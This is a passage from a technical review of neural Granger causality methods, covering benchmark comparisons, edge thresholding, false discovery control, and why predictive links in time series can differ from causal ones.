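| JRNGC, squared penalty | 0.666 | 0.678 | 0.650 | 0.597 | 0.560 |
| NAVAR with LSTMs, original paper | 0.715 | 0.682 | 0.695 | 0.599 | 0.597 |
| NAVAR with LSTMs, run for the JRNGC paper | 0.544 | 0.473 | 0.497 | 0.477 | 0.466 |
| True edges among all pairs | 1.3% | 1.2% | 1.7% | 3.9% | 5.6% |

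The two reports on the cMLP and cLSTM conflict less than they seem to. Tank and colleagues showed their scores only in charts and described them relative to three older methods, and a model can outperform all three with an AUROC near 0.6.

Training also differed. The 2018 objective has only the group penalty. Khanna and Tan added a ridge penalty, which they set by cross-validation to a heavy 5.0 for both models on the first *E. coli* network. They used a fixed learning rate, while Tank and colleagues searched for a good step size at every update. Either difference could change which weak edges survive, though nobody has tested this directly.

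The scoring of self-effects is an unlikely cause. The true networks have no self-effects, and Khanna and Tan left them out of the scoring. Counting them as false edges would lower the cMLP's score from 0.644 to 0.637 at worst.

NAVAR's scores fell by 0.12 to 0.21 when the JRNGC paper reran it with the original paper's settings, dropping below chance on four of the five networks. A method's DREAM3 score therefore depends heavily on who ran it, and most of the gaps between methods in the table are smaller than these drops.

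JRNGC's AUPRC results are more encouraging. It scored 0.198 and 0.202 on the *E. coli* networks, about 16 times the chance level, and 0.172, 0.142 and 0.130 on the yeast networks. The score on the third yeast network is only a little over twice the chance level. These scores come from JRNGC's own paper, and judging by the NAVAR rows, another group needs to rerun the experiments.

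## From scores to a list of edges

GVAR, NAVAR and JRNGC each produce a matrix with one strength for each ordered pair of series. A biologist who wants to check gene links in the laboratory needs a list of them, so someone has to decide which strengths count as edges.

A single cutoff can recover the graph only if every true edge scores higher than every non-edge. *SCDM* (2026), which proposes a method for large non-linear systems, proves that thresholding works if the errors from limited data, imperfect training and the way of computing the scores are small enough relative to the gap between edges and non-edges. For example, if perfect scores would be at least 0.4 for every edge and zero for every non-edge, a cutoff of 0.2 works as long as no score is off by 0.2 or more. On real data nobody knows the gap, so an analyst cannot use the theorem to choose the cutoff.

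### Exact zeros

The proximal updates of the cMLP, cLSTM and eSRU can set whole blocks of weights to zero. The remaining blocks are the edges, so no cutoff should be needed. But Marcinkevičs and Vogt found that the eSRU set no weights to zero on the simulated fMRI data, and the cLSTM set none to zero on the Lotka–Volterra system. They warn that the eSRU's updates can remove all of the weights or none of them, even on fairly simple data.

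The penalty can also leave far too many blocks above zero, as it did for the cMLP on Lorenz-96 at F = 40. The cMLP had an accuracy of 0.683 and a balanced accuracy of 0.805. With 60 true edges among 380 candidates, these figures imply that it found about 59 true edges and reported about 120 false ones. Its AUROC was 0.979, so the sizes of the weights ranked true edges above false ones almost perfectly. GVAR, with the cutoff procedure described below, found about 48 true edges and reported about 9 false ones.

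### TCDF's shuffling test

TCDF, which Nauta, Bucur and Seifert published in 2019, trains one convolutional network per target. Each network first scales every input series by a learned attention score, and the series with high scores become candidate causes.

TCDF then shuffles each candidate's values in time and runs the trained network again. Suppose training lowered the forecast error from 1.0 to 0.4, an improvement of 0.6. With the significance setting α at 0.8, a candidate stays if the error after shuffling is at least 1.0 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.52, which means shuffling has to undo at least a fifth of the improvement.

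Despite its name, α is not a significance level. A significance level is a probability and cannot exceed 1, but Marcinkevičs and Vogt tried values of α up to 2.5. The test also has no p-value, because a single shuffle does not show how much the error would rise by chance for an irrelevant series. In their comparison, TCDF produced the best graph on the simulated fMRI data, with a balanced accuracy of 0.728, but scored 0.500 on Lotka–Volterra, the same as guessing.

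### Running the recording backwards

GVAR's coefficients never reach exactly zero, so Marcinkevičs and Vogt choose a cutoff by comparing the links found in the recording with those found when it is reversed in time. If series 1 drives series 2 after a delay, series 2 moves first in the reversed recording, so the link should change direction. A spurious link may keep the same direction. For example, if two sensors record the same slowly varying signal and one is noisier, the cleaner sensor's past improves the forecast of the noisier one in both the original and the reversed recording.

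The procedure works as follows:

1. Train a GVAR on the recording and compute its matrix of scores.
2. Train another GVAR on the reversed recording, compute its scores and swap the direction of every arrow.
3. Cut both matrices at the same quantile, so that both graphs keep the same number of entries. Repeat this for 20 evenly spaced quantiles from 0 to 1.
4. Measure the agreement between the two graphs at each quantile by balanced accuracy, treating each graph in turn as the truth and averaging. Graphs with no edges, only self-effects or every possible edge get an agreement of 0.
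5. Apply the quantile with the highest agreement to the scores from the original recording.

Take three series with the true graph 1 → 2 → 3, and suppose the two models give these scores:

| Link | Original recording | Reversed recording, arrows swapped |
|---|---|---|
| 1 → 2 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 2 → 3 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 1 → 3 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| 3 → 1 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| 3 → 2 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| 2 → 1 | 0.05 | 0.15 |

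The 0.30 in the top row is the second model's score for 2 → 1. We assume the three self-effects score above 0.7 in both models, so both graphs always keep them.

If each graph keeps one link besides the self-effects, the original gives 1 → 2 and the reversal gives 2 → 3. The graphs share three of their four edges and four of their five non-edges, so their agreement is (0.75 + 0.80)/2 ≈ 0.78. With two links, both graphs have 1 → 2 and 2 → 3, and the agreement is 1. With three links it falls to 0.75, because the original adds 1 → 3 and the reversal adds 2 → 1. It is 0.36 with four links and 0.44 with five. The procedure therefore keeps two links, which are the correct ones in this example.

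In one simulation each of Lorenz-96 and Lotka–Volterra, the cutoff with the highest agreement also gave the graph closest to the true one. But Winkler and colleagues' 2016 proof that time reversal is valid covers only linear autoregressive processes of finite order.

The product from the first section shows how reversal can fail outside that class. If x is the product of the previous values of a and b, which are independent with mean zero, then a and b Granger-cause x. In the reversed recording x comes first, but a product of 2 could come from a positive or a negative a, so the best forecast of a is still zero. The same is true of b, so both arrows disappear instead of flipping.

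The procedure also cannot return an empty graph. Marcinkevičs and Vogt state that they assume the true graph is not trivial. Given completely unrelated series, the procedure will still return whichever links happen to agree best.

The grid of 20 quantiles is too coarse for large systems. With 100 series, the matrix has 10,000 entries. The strictest cutoff keeps one entry and the next keeps about 526, of which at most 100 are self-effects. On a DREAM3 network with 125 true edges, the analyst would therefore get either almost no links or at least 426 between different series. A finer grid would fix this.

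### Controlling false discoveries

None of these methods controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false edges among those reported. The standard way to control it is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which requires a p-value for each of the m candidate edges. For a target rate q, the procedure finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most qk/m, and accepts the k edges with the smallest p-values. With 9,900 candidates and q = 0.05, it accepts at least 100 edges if the hundredth smallest p-value is at most about 0.0005.

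The correction works only if the p-values are valid. Marcinkevičs and Vogt applied Benjamini–Hochberg at 5% to the F-tests of their linear VAR. On Lotka–Volterra, the VAR's accuracy of 0.383 and balanced accuracy of 0.635 imply that it found about 38 of the 40 true edges and reported about 230 false ones. About 86% of the edges it reported were therefore false, against a target of 5%. The F-test's p-values assume a linear model, but the Lotka–Volterra equations contain products of predator and prey populations.

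#### Surrogate data

One way to get p-values from a neural network is to train it again on surrogate data, in which the series keep their own character but have no links. The appendix of *Jacobian Regularizer-based Neural Granger Causality* builds surrogates from pieces that don't line up in time, such as steps 0 to 100 of series 1, 50 to 150 of series 2 and 100 to 200 of series 3. For a VAR with 10 series, it trains the model on 50 such data sets and sets the cutoff at the mean surrogate score plus two standard deviations. (The text calls this the 3-sigma rule.)

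If the surrogate scores follow a normal distribution, an unrelated pair crosses that cutoff 2.3% of the time. This would produce about 2 false edges among the 90 pairs of 10 series, and about 225 among the 9,900 pairs of 100 series. The shifts also use up data quickly, and with 100 series the last piece would end at step 5,050.

Liu and colleagues object that series with a strong rhythm can stay partly synchronised with the others after a time shift, and that the time-shift method does not correct for the number of tests. They use phase randomisation, which splits a series into waves, keeps the size of each wave and draws its starting point at random. The resulting surrogate series has the same autocorrelation as the original but no relation to the other series. They retrain their network on N surrogate data sets. The p-value of an edge is the share of those data sets in which it scored at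 least as high as in the real data. They then select edges using the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure at a 5% false discovery rate.

This design comes closer to controlling the false discovery rate than the others, but it needs a very large N. With 100 surrogates, an unrelated edge has a 1 in 101 chance of outscoring them all. Its p-value is then zero, so Benjamini–Hochberg accepts it regardless of the number of tests. Among 9,900 unrelated pairs, about 98 would pass this way.

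The usual remedy is to count the real data as one more surrogate, so no p-value is below 1/101. Benjamini–Hochberg would then accept no edges unless about 1,960 of them reached that minimum. To accept as few as 100 edges, the analyst would have to train the network about 2,000 times.

The surrogates also break every link between the series at once. In the real data, a series that merely correlates with a true cause may therefore score higher than it does in any surrogate, and the test would accept it as a cause.

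#### Tests without retraining

*Inferring Active Neural Circuits Using Diffusion Scores* (Kinger, Bertram and colleagues, 2026) avoids the repeated training. Using recordings of whole-brain activity in the worm *C. elegans*, a network learns how the log-probability of a short window of activity changes with each value in the window. For two neurons at different times, the average product of these slopes gives the average derivative of the later activity with respect to the earlier one, up to sign and a scaling by the noise. This holds only if the noise is additive and Gaussian.

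They then test whether each average differs from zero, using data that the network did not train on and standard errors that allow for autocorrelation. To control false discoveries, they use the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure, which is valid under any dependence between the tests. It divides the Benjamini–Hochberg limit by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m, which is about 9.8 for m = 9,900 candidate edges, so weak edges are much harder to detect.

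This method estimates a signed average, so effects that change sign can cancel. In the product example, the test would miss both edges no matter how long the recording is.

*Deep learning based doubly robust test for Granger causality* tests one pair of series, X and Y, at a time. One network forecasts Y from its own past, and another learns the distribution of X's past given Y's past. The test checks whether Y's forecast errors are related to the part of X's past that Y's past cannot predict. The bias of the test statistic depends on the product of the two networks' errors, so the test can be accurate even when each network is only moderately accurate. A bootstrap reuses the fitted networks to find the critical value.

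The test controls the chance of a false positive for a single pair in long recordings, but this does not by itself control the false discovery rate over a graph. An analyst could apply Benjamini–Hochberg to its p-values, but would need a separate density network for each of the 9,900 ordered pairs. The graph would also include indirect links, because the test conditions only on the two series.

*High-Dimensional Knockoffs Inference for Time Series Data* (2021) selects inputs without p-values. A knockoff is a synthetic copy of an input that imitates its correlations with the other inputs but carries no extra information about the target. An input counts as relevant only if it scores clearly higher than its copy. Neighbouring time points depend on each other, which breaks the usual guarantee, so the method works on subsamples whose time points are further apart and then combines the results.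 This controls the false discovery rate as the recording gets longer, if the dependence fades over time and the copies are accurate enough.

Few comparisons of methods use any of this. *Robust Causal Discovery in Real-World Time Series with Power-Laws* (2025) omits the correction from its main experiments to stay comparable with other work, but recommends it in the appendix for judging whole graphs. Redden and colleagues report a false discovery rate for each method, but they calculate it afterwards from the known graph.

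### How scoring choices change the numbers

Computing AUROC doesn't require choosing a graph, whether the ranking comes from a sweep of penalty strengths or from the sizes of the weights. This is why the cMLP could score 0.979 on Lorenz-96 even though the graph it produced had two false edges for every true one. AUROC is a fair measure of the ranking, but it doesn't measure the errors that come from choosing a cutoff.

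Tuning on the true graph also inflates scores. Marcinkevičs and Vogt chose each method's settings this way, with the stated aim of comparing "best achievable" performance. If 20 settings of a method are equally good and their scores differ only by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.03, the best score will on average be about 0.056 above the mean, which is more than many published gaps between methods. The gain is larger for methods with more settings to search.

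Two recent benchmarks do the same and acknowledge the problem. In *CausalRivers*, Stein, Shadaydeh and colleagues (2025) test methods on water flow measured at stations in German rivers. They report the AUROC of the best combination of settings, partly to avoid choosing a cutoff, but warn that this may overestimate performance when results vary a lot between settings or when a good cutoff is hard to find.

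In *CausalCompass*, Yi, Shen and colleagues (2026) report the settings with the best AUPRC on each data set. They also ran every method with one fixed configuration and reached essentially the same conclusions. But they picked that configuration for its average score across all scenarios, which again requires the true graphs. They concede that an analyst with real data cannot tune a cutoff against the true graph.

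Kinger and colleagues tune without a known graph by choosing the settings that maximise the ratio of the average edge strength in the data to the average strength after they shuffle the network's outputs in time. They rejected validation loss for tuning because it did not track how well the model recovered edges.

### Self-links in the simulated fMRI data

Published results on simulated fMRI show how much the treatment of self-effects matters. Marcinkevičs and Vogt leave them out and report an AUROC of 0.616 and an AUPRC of 0.191 for the cMLP on simulation 3 of NetSim. *Jacobian Regularizer-based Neural Granger Causality* reports 0.875 and 0.726 for the cMLP on the same simulation.

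The paper states that 14.67% of the possible edges are true. With 15 brain regions, the full matrix has 225 cells, and 33 of 225 is 14.67%. Without the diagonal there are 210 cells, and no whole number of edges gives that percentage. So the 33 true edges very probably include 15 self-links, which leaves 18 edges between regions.

The other paper's figures also fit 18 edges. Its linear VAR has an accuracy of 0.910 and a balanced accuracy of 0.513, which is possible with 18 true edges among 210 cells but not with 33. Another hint is that CR-VAE, a near-chance method, has an AUPRC of 0.152 in the JRNGC paper, close to 33/225 = 0.147 and well above 18/210 = 0.086.

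Self-links are easy to predict, and they count towards the scores. A method that ranked the 15 self-links first and ordered everything else at random would have an AUROC of (15 + 18 × 0.5)/33 = 0.73 and an AUPRC of about 0.6. The next table adds this hypothetical method to the published results. Each pair of scores lists AUROC first and AUPRC second, and the middle column gives the numbers of true and false edges implied by the accuracy and balanced accuracy.

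| | Marcinkevičs and Vogt, no self-links | True / false edges in the graph | JRNGC paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear VAR | 0.615 / 0.175 | 1 / 2 | – |
| cMLP | 0.616 / 0.191 | 6 / 20 | 0.875 / 0.726 |
| cLSTM | 0.663 / 0.234 | 8 / 26 | 0.845 / 0.644 |
| eSRU | 0.654 / 0.190 | no zeros | 0.743 / 0.514 |
| GVAR | 0.687 / 0.289 | 8 / 31 | – |
| TCDF | 0.812 / 0.368 | 9 / 13 | – |
| NAVAR (MLP) | – | – | 0.840 / 0.477 |
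| JGC | – | – | 0.912 / 0.536 |
| JRNGC, squared penalty | – | – | 0.898 / 0.749 |
| Self-links first, the rest random | 0.50 / 0.09 | – | 0.73 / 0.6 |

If the JRNGC paper counted self-links in its scores, eSRU, NAVAR and JGC all have lower AUPRCs than the imaginary method, and the cMLP's 0.726 is much less impressive than it looks.

However, self-links do not explain the whole gap. If the cMLP with an AUROC of 0.616 had also ranked all 15 self-links first, its score would have risen to 0.79, about two thirds of the way to 0.875. An AUROC of 0.875 with self-links implies at least 0.77 without them.

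The recordings also differ. Marcinkevičs and Vogt averaged over five replicates of the simulation, and the cMLP's AUROC had a standard deviation of 0.068. The JRNGC paper trained five times on the first simulated subject only, so its standard deviation of 0.014 reflects randomness in training, not differences between subjects. That subject may be an easy one. The cMLP's settings were different too; for example, the JRNGC paper added a ridge penalty.

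JRNGC's AUPRC depends heavily on the number of residual layers, which an analyst would have to guess. On the fMRI data, it was 0.749 with no residual layers and 0.329 with five. On Lorenz-96 at F = 40, it was 0.692 with none and 0.989 with five.

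## When a predictive link is not a causal one

Even a method that recovers the Granger graph without error may not recover the causal graph. In a causal graph, an arrow j → i means that changing series j while holding the other series fixed would change series i. Granger's definition uses only forecasts, so it doesn't establish what such a change would do.

### When the two graphs agree

The textbook chapter *Time Series* proves that the two graphs are the same under certain conditions. It assumes that each value of a series is a function of some earlier values, called its parents, and of random noise. For a real analysis to return the causal graph, four things must hold:

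- No unrecorded variable drives two or more of the recorded series (causal sufficiency).
- No series affects another within a single time step.
- Every causal arrow shows up as a statistical dependence, with no exact cancellation (faithfulness).
- The analyst has enough data, and a flexible enough forecaster, to get close to the best possible forecast.

The theorem itself needs only the first three, because it concerns the exact probability distribution and not a finite recording.

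If there is no arrow j → i, j's past adds nothing to a forecast of i that already uses the past of i and of every other series. Any route from i's current value to j's past must start along an arrow into that value or an arrow out of it. A route that starts along an arrow into it first reaches one of i's parents, which is a past value of i or of some series other than j. The forecast already uses that parent, so j's past adds nothing along this route. A route that starts along an arrow out of it leads to later values. Because no arrow points back in time, this route can return to j's past only through a later value that two of its arrows enter. Two causes of a common effect carry no information about each other unless the effect is known, and the forecast doesn't use future values, so j's past adds nothing along this route either. If there is an arrow j → i, faithfulness guarantees that j's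 past does help.

"Help" has Chamberlain's broader meaning here, so an arrow into i counts even if the source series affects only the variance of i. A network trained on squared error would miss such an arrow.

Researchers can weaken some of these conditions. *Time Series* shows that, for two series, a milder condition can replace faithfulness if every combination of values is possible. *Double Machine Learning Based Structure Identification from Temporal Data* (2023) proves a similar equivalence for the direct causes of one target series, without faithfulness, and allows hidden variables that connect the candidate causes to each other. The equivalence can fail if a hidden variable also drives the target.

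### A hidden driver

Let Z be white noise (no value depends on earlier ones) with variance 1, and suppose nobody records it. Z drives X after one step and Y after two:

$$X_t = Z_{t-1} + e^X_t, \qquad Y_t = Z_{t-2} + e^Y_t,$$

where both noise terms have variance 0.25. Y has variance 1.25, and its own past is no help in forecasting it. But $X_{t-1}$ is a noisy reading of $Z_{t-2}$, the value that is about to drive Y. The best forecast is $0.8\,X_{t-1}$, and its error variance is 1.25 − 1/1.25 = 0.45. By Granger's definition there is a strong edge X → Y. An experimenter who set X to 3 would see no change in Y at all.

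Y's past doesn't help to forecast X, so the graph has only one arrow, from X to Y, which makes the link look more causal. *Time Series* gives the prices of butter and cheese as a real example. Both follow the price of milk, but cheese takes longer to make, so the butter price appears to drive the cheese price.

Peters, Janzing and Schölkopf (2012), in *Causal Inference on Time Series using Structural Equation Models*, simulated the same arrangement with series that also depended on their own past values. They generated 100 data sets of 1,000 steps for each level of autocorrelation in Z. Granger causality wrongly found X → Y at every level. When Z was strongly autocorrelated, it also found Y → X, because Y then contained extra information about Z's later values.

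Their own method, TiMINo, fits a model and then checks whether the leftover noise is independent of the series. If no model passes, it returns no answer. Here it correctly stayed undecided at every level. But the check relies on non-Gaussian noise, and all the methods failed when the noise was Gaussian and Z had no autocorrelation.

A hidden mediator is a milder problem. Suppose X drives Z and Z drives Y, and Z is again unrecorded. The edge X → Y appears in the Granger graph, and changing X does change Y. *Causal Lag Structure Discovery in Confounded Time Series via Orthogonalized Adaptive Estimation* (2026) therefore classes X → Y as an indirect edge rather than a failure of Granger causality. The edge is an error only if the reader takes it to mean a direct effect.

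### Effects faster than the recording

The proof above breaks down if a parent can lie in the present, because the forecast uses only the past. Suppose Z drives A after one step, and A drives B within the same step:

$$A_t = Z_{t-1} + e^A_t, \qquad B_t = A_t + e^B_t .$$

All three series are observed, and Z is again white noise. The past of Z is very useful for forecasting B, but the past of A is useless because B depends on the current value of A. The Granger graph therefore has the edges Z → A and Z → B, while the causal graph is Z → A → B.

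Adding A's current value to the forecast of B loses the direction of influence, because B's current value would help to forecast A just as well. *Time Series* recommends using only past values, even when same-step effects are likely. With only two series and no hidden variable, A must still influence B if A's past helps to forecast B.

Many same-step effects are really delayed effects in a recording that is too slow. Take the chain X → Z → Y, with a delay of one step per link, where X is white noise and the other two series have no memory of their own. If the analyst has only every second step, then

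$$Y_t = X_{t-2} + e^Z_{t-1} + e^Y_t .$$

X affects Y through Z, but the value of Z that carried the effect fell between two observations. In the recorded data, X appears to act directly on Y, and Z looks unrelated to both.

In a VAR with one lag, keeping only every m-th step replaces the coefficient matrix A with its m-th power. This can add an edge. Suppose that in the chain X → Z → Y both links have a coefficient of 1, and each series also depends on its own last value with a coefficient of 0.5. Keeping every second step then gives A², which has the edges X → Z, Z → Y and X → Y, each with a coefficient of 1. Edges can also vanish. If X drives Y, and X and Y depend on their own last values with coefficients of 0.5 and −0.5, the two paths from X to Y over two steps cancel exactly, whatever the strength of the link. The link then appears only as a correlation between the errors of X and Y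 in the same step, which a Granger test does not use.

The subsampled graph is still correct in the limited sense that setting X at one recorded moment changes Y at the next, but it misrepresents the mechanism.

### The "true" graph of Lorenz-96

Continuous systems have no natural time step, so every recording of them is a subsample. Elvira (2026), in *From Granger causality to causal structure in dynamical systems*, works this out for a linear system $\dot{x} = Gx$ plus random forcing. Over a sampling interval Δt, the coefficient matrix is

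$$\exp(G\,\Delta t) = I + \Delta t\, G + \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta t^2 G^2 + \dots$$

The first power of G contains the direct links. The second power contains every path of two links, so a chain 1 → 2 → 3 produces an extra edge 1 → 3. Longer paths add weaker edges.

Lorenz-96 is non-linear, but the same thing happens. Researchers take its graph from the differential equation, in which site i responds to sites i − 2, i − 1, i + 1 and itself. *Mask2Cause* (2026) treats this as a strict dependence at lag 1. But in the sampled series, site i + 2 also affects site i through site i + 1. By a rough calculation from the formula above, the sizes of the effects are about $\Delta t\,x_{i-1}$ for the direct effect of site i + 1 and $\tfrac12 \Delta t^2\, x_i\, x_{i-1}$ for the indirect effect of site i + 2. With the usual step of 0.05, the indirect effect is an eighth as strong as the direct one if $x_i$ is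 5, and half as strong if $x_i$ is 20, which the series can reach at F = 40.

In principle, a perfect method with unlimited data would find an edge between every pair of sites, and most of these edges would count as false when scored against the published graph. This lowers AUROC only slightly as long as the direct effects still rank first. The published graph approximates the dependencies in the sampled series well at F = 10 and less well at F = 40.

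*Neural graphical modelling in continuous-time* (2021) avoids the problem by modelling rates of change directly. In its tests on a Lorenz system with 10 series, discrete-time methods gave very uneven results when observations were sparse or irregular.

### Noisy recordings

In the earlier chain X → Z → Y, measurement noise can create a false edge even when every step is recorded. Suppose that Z and Y each have noise of variance 0.25. If the sensors are perfect, Z alone forecasts Y with an error variance of 0.25, and X adds nothing. If the sensor on Z adds noise, also with variance 0.25, the best forecast of Y is $0.5\,\tilde{Z}_{t-1} + 0.5\,X_{t-2}$, where $\tilde{Z}$ is the noisy reading. X gets as much weight as the noisy reading because it helps to estimate the true value of Z. Leaving X out raises the error variance from 0.375 to 0.458, so the Granger graph contains a false direct edge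 X → Y.

The same applies to a common driver recorded with noise. In the hidden-driver example, suppose the analyst records Z, but with measurement noise of variance 0.25. This weakens the false edge from X to Y but does not remove it, because X's past still cuts the error of Y's forecast from 0.45 to 0.36.

Noise also hides true edges, because it pulls their coefficients towards zero. Elvira simulated a chain of five series, each driving the next with a coefficient of 0.6, and added measurement noise of increasing size. Each run had 500 observations. The table compares Granger tests on a VAR with GraphEM, a method that models the noise explicitly:

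| Standard deviation of noise | Coefficient of a true edge in the VAR | VAR: recall / precision | GraphEM: recall / precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 1.00 / 0.99 | 1.00 / 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.31–0.38 | 1.00 / 0.96 | 1.00 / 0.37 |
| 1.5 | 0.19–0.27 | 0.82 / 0.96 | 1.00 / 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.13–0.19 | 0.38 / 0.94 | 1.00 / 0.31 |

GraphEM found every true edge but also many false ones, partly because Elvira used a fixed cutoff of 0.05. The VAR had a higher F1 score at every noise level.

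The VAR has high precision here because the false edges are too weak to pass the test in such a short recording. In a similar noisy system with 200,000 observations and three lags, ordinary least squares gave 50 directed coefficients where the real system had nine.

### Series that can stand in for each other

Faithfulness fails when one series determines another exactly. *Time Series* takes an example from Ay and Polani in which X copies Y's last value and Y copies X's last value. Changing X at one moment changes Y one step later, X one step after that, and so on indefinitely. But each series always equals its own value two steps back, so its own past already predicts it perfectly. The other series' past cannot improve the forecast, and the Granger graph is empty.

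With a little noise in the copying, both edges return but are very weak. For binary series, the information that X's past adds about Y approaches zero as the noise does, although X's influence on Y stays strong. *Time Series* calls the noise-free case rather artificial and considers measuring strength the more practical problem.

Synchronised series are more common than exact copies. Suppose X drives W, and a third series Y equals X plus noise with variance 0.01. X has variance 1, and the noise in W has variance 0.25. Removing X from the forecast of W raises the error variance only from 0.25 to 0.26, because Y can take its place. A penalised network might drop X because keeping it improves the forecast so little. If the sensor on X adds noise with variance 0.09, the best forecast of W gives Y nine times the weight of X, even though Y has no effect on W.

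### Why a better network does not help

The best possible forecast uses all the false edges above. A more flexible network gets closer to that forecast, so it finds these edges more reliably. Penalties don't remove them either, because the edges can be strong. In the hidden-driver example, X's past cuts Y's forecast error variance by 64%.

In a second system, X is white noise with variance 1.25, and $Y_t$ is $0.8\,X_{t-1}$ plus noise with variance 0.45, so X does drive Y. If all the noise is Gaussian, X and Y have exactly the same joint distribution here as in the system with the hidden driver. Any method that uses only these two series, whatever its network, penalty or cutoff, must therefore give the same answer for both systems and be wrong about one of them.

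Longer recordings weaken edges that appear by chance, but they strengthen the evidence for false edges caused by a hidden mediator. Elvira removed the middle series from the five-series chain, so that series 2 could affect series 4 only through the hidden series. The F-statistic for the false direct edge 2 → 4 rose from 19.1 with 2,000 observations to 799.8 with 50,000.

Flexibility does help with the last of the four conditions. A linear test can miss a non-linear link or detect one that does not exist, and Peters and colleagues warn that an analyst whose model is wrong may draw false conclusions without noticing. A neural network can correct this kind of error because it comes from a poor fit.

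### Using several environments: InvarGC

If one recording cannot separate a real link from a hidden driver, several recordings under different conditions might. Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *InvarGC*, train one model on data from N environments, such as a factory in normal operation and during various faults. The forecast of each series has a part that all environments share and a deviation specific to each environment. The model also learns extra input series to stand for hidden drivers. Group penalties push most shared links and deviations to zero. (A later version of the paper calls the method GRACE, but it has nothing to do with Fesanghary and Havaldar's method of that name.)

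The later version of the paper points out that a link can stay the same in every environment and still be false, because a stable hidden driver produces the same false link everywhere. The useful evidence comes from links that change. Suppose an edge has a true coefficient of 0.5 and a hidden driver adds 0.3, so its apparent coefficient is 0.8. If an intervention in one of five environments weakens the true effect to 0.05, the apparent coefficient there falls to 0.35. A false edge with an apparent coefficient of 0.8 would have no true effect to weaken, so it would stay at 0.8 in all five.

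Zhang and colleagues prove that their approach identifies the environments in which an edge changed, and so confirms that the edge is real, if four conditions hold. The intervention must affect that edge in at least one environment but fewer than half. The change must be large compared with the penalty. Interventions may change existing edges but not create new ones. The hidden driver must contribute the same amount to the apparent coefficient in every environment. The proof covers only linear systems with unlimited data.

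The last condition is more demanding than it sounds. In the hidden-driver example, the apparent coefficient of X is 0.8 because X's own noise has a variance of 0.25. If that variance rises to 1 in one environment, the coefficient falls to 0.5, although no link has changed. The method could then infer a nonexistent edge from this change.

On simulated data with five series, one hidden driver and three environments, InvarGC ranked every edge correctly, with AUROC and AUPRC of 1.00 on both linear and non-linear systems. The eSRU scored 0.98 and 0.96 on the non-linear system. Zhang and colleagues generated these data from the model that InvarGC assumes. On a simulated chemical plant with one driver removed, InvarGC's AUPRC was 0.438 with the fault recordings and 0.357 without them, compared with 0.410 and 0.314 for Tank and colleagues' method. On river data with a hidden common source, InvarGC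 scored 0.934, compared with 0.869 for the best rival. Floods and plant faults are not controlled interventions, so the river and plant results don't test the theorem.

In other experiments, InvarGC's estimates got worse as more environments changed. With five environments and a true coefficient of 0.5, the estimate was 0.49 when one environment had changed, 0.36 when two had, and 0.07 when three had. Under strong hidden driving, the edge that an intervention had changed stood out clearly, but a real edge that no intervention had changed varied between environments by an amount within the range of the false edges. So InvarGC can confirm only links that something has disturbed.

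### A check for missing memory

*Conditioning-Depth Diagnostics for Hidden Memory in Temporal Causal Discovery* (Adedayo, 2026) proposes a test that can warn of a problem with the graph but doesn't try to repair it. If the recorded series contain everything relevant, the graph should stop changing once the analysis uses enough of the past. Adedayo therefore looks for edges at lag 1 only, repeats the analysis while controlling for one to seven past steps, and measures the share of edges that change each time.

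In simulations with 10 series and 2,000 steps, a system without hidden variables gave the same graph at every depth in all ten runs. Adding a hidden driver with memory made the graph vary with depth in all ten runs for one version of the learning method and in eight for the other. Adedayo also planned to test systems with longer delays, but dropped them because three of the ten runs in each group diverged numerically.

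In recordings of 25 neurons from each of four zebrafish larvae, controlling for a second past step removed between 8% and 27% of the edges, which suggests that one past step is not enough. This change was not unusual in a formal comparison with 200 artificial data sets, whose edges changed even more. The artificial data came from a one-lag model with residuals reshuffled in blocks of 50 steps. Those residuals still contained some memory, so the artificial data probably did too, which would make the comparison too lenient.

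The check cannot identify what caused a warning, since a wrong number of lags, slow sampling, sensor noise and drift can all produce the same one. It can also miss a hidden driver. In the two-series example, Z has no memory, so $X_{t-1}$ forecasts Y equally well however much history the analyst adds, and the graph stays the same even though it is wrong.

### Modelling what nobody recorded

Elvira recommends moving the graph from the recorded series to the hidden state behind them. A state-space model has two equations:

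$$x_t = A\,x_{t-1} + w_t, \qquad y_t = H x_t + v_t .$$

The recorded series y are noisy measurements of a hidden state x, and the matrix H describes which parts of the state each sensor picks up. The non-zero entries of A define the graph. Sensor noise has its own term v, and the state can include unmeasured variables.

In the chain with the missing middle series, an ordinary Granger analysis found the two true links between recorded series, plus three false ones. GraphEM, which fits a state-space model with a sparsity penalty, recovered the whole chain, including the hidden series. This was a single run with 50,000 observations, and Elvira gave the method the correct H and the correct number of hidden variables. With four state variables instead of five, GraphEM could not recover the hidden series.

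If we replace x with any invertible mixture of its components and adjust A, H and the noise to match, the recorded data stay the same, but the pattern of zeros in A usually changes. This ambiguity disappears if there are at least as many sensors as state variables and H is known and keeps the variables distinct. With a hidden variable there are usually fewer sensors than state variables, and a sparsity penalty then selects one of the models that fit equally well, which may be the wrong one. In the two-series example, a preference for fewer arrows favours the false graph, because the false explanation has one arrow, X → Y, while the true one has three, along with Z and a stored copy of Z's last value.

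Physical knowledge can settle such ties. Elvira also compared methods on simulated electrical signals from nine channels of a heart catheter, where a wave can pass only between neighbouring electrodes. In all nine test settings, the best method was one that ruled out distant links in advance. Replacing a linear test with a non-linear one made little difference.

Even a correct A supports a causal reading only if the noise terms of the different state variables are independent and the state includes every relevant process. Most systems that researchers want to model with neural networks are non-linear, and Elvira notes that nobody yet knows in general when the hidden state and its graph can be recovered for such systems.

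### Granger graphs as a source of hypotheses

Shojaie and Fox conclude that the assumptions needed to interpret Granger causality as causation are unlikely to hold in practice, even less likely to hold together, and impossible for an analyst to verify. They cite a 1982 commentary in which Granger causality indicated that US gross national product causes sunspots. They still defend the method as a way to study associations over time.

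The strongest argument for using a Granger graph when its links may not be causal is that experiments are expensive and the graph shortens the list of links a laboratory has to test. The graph is useful as long as its top candidates are causal much more often than randomly chosen pairs, even if some of its links are wrong.

Several kinds of false edge would pass an experiment that disturbs X and measures Y. If X acts on Y through a mediator that is hidden, badly measured, or active only between two observations, disturbing X does change Y, and researchers could look for the missing step later. Edges from a hidden or badly measured common driver would fail, as would an edge credited to a series that is only synchronised with the true cause. Before spending money on an edge, a researcher should therefore ask what else could drive both series, and record it if possible.

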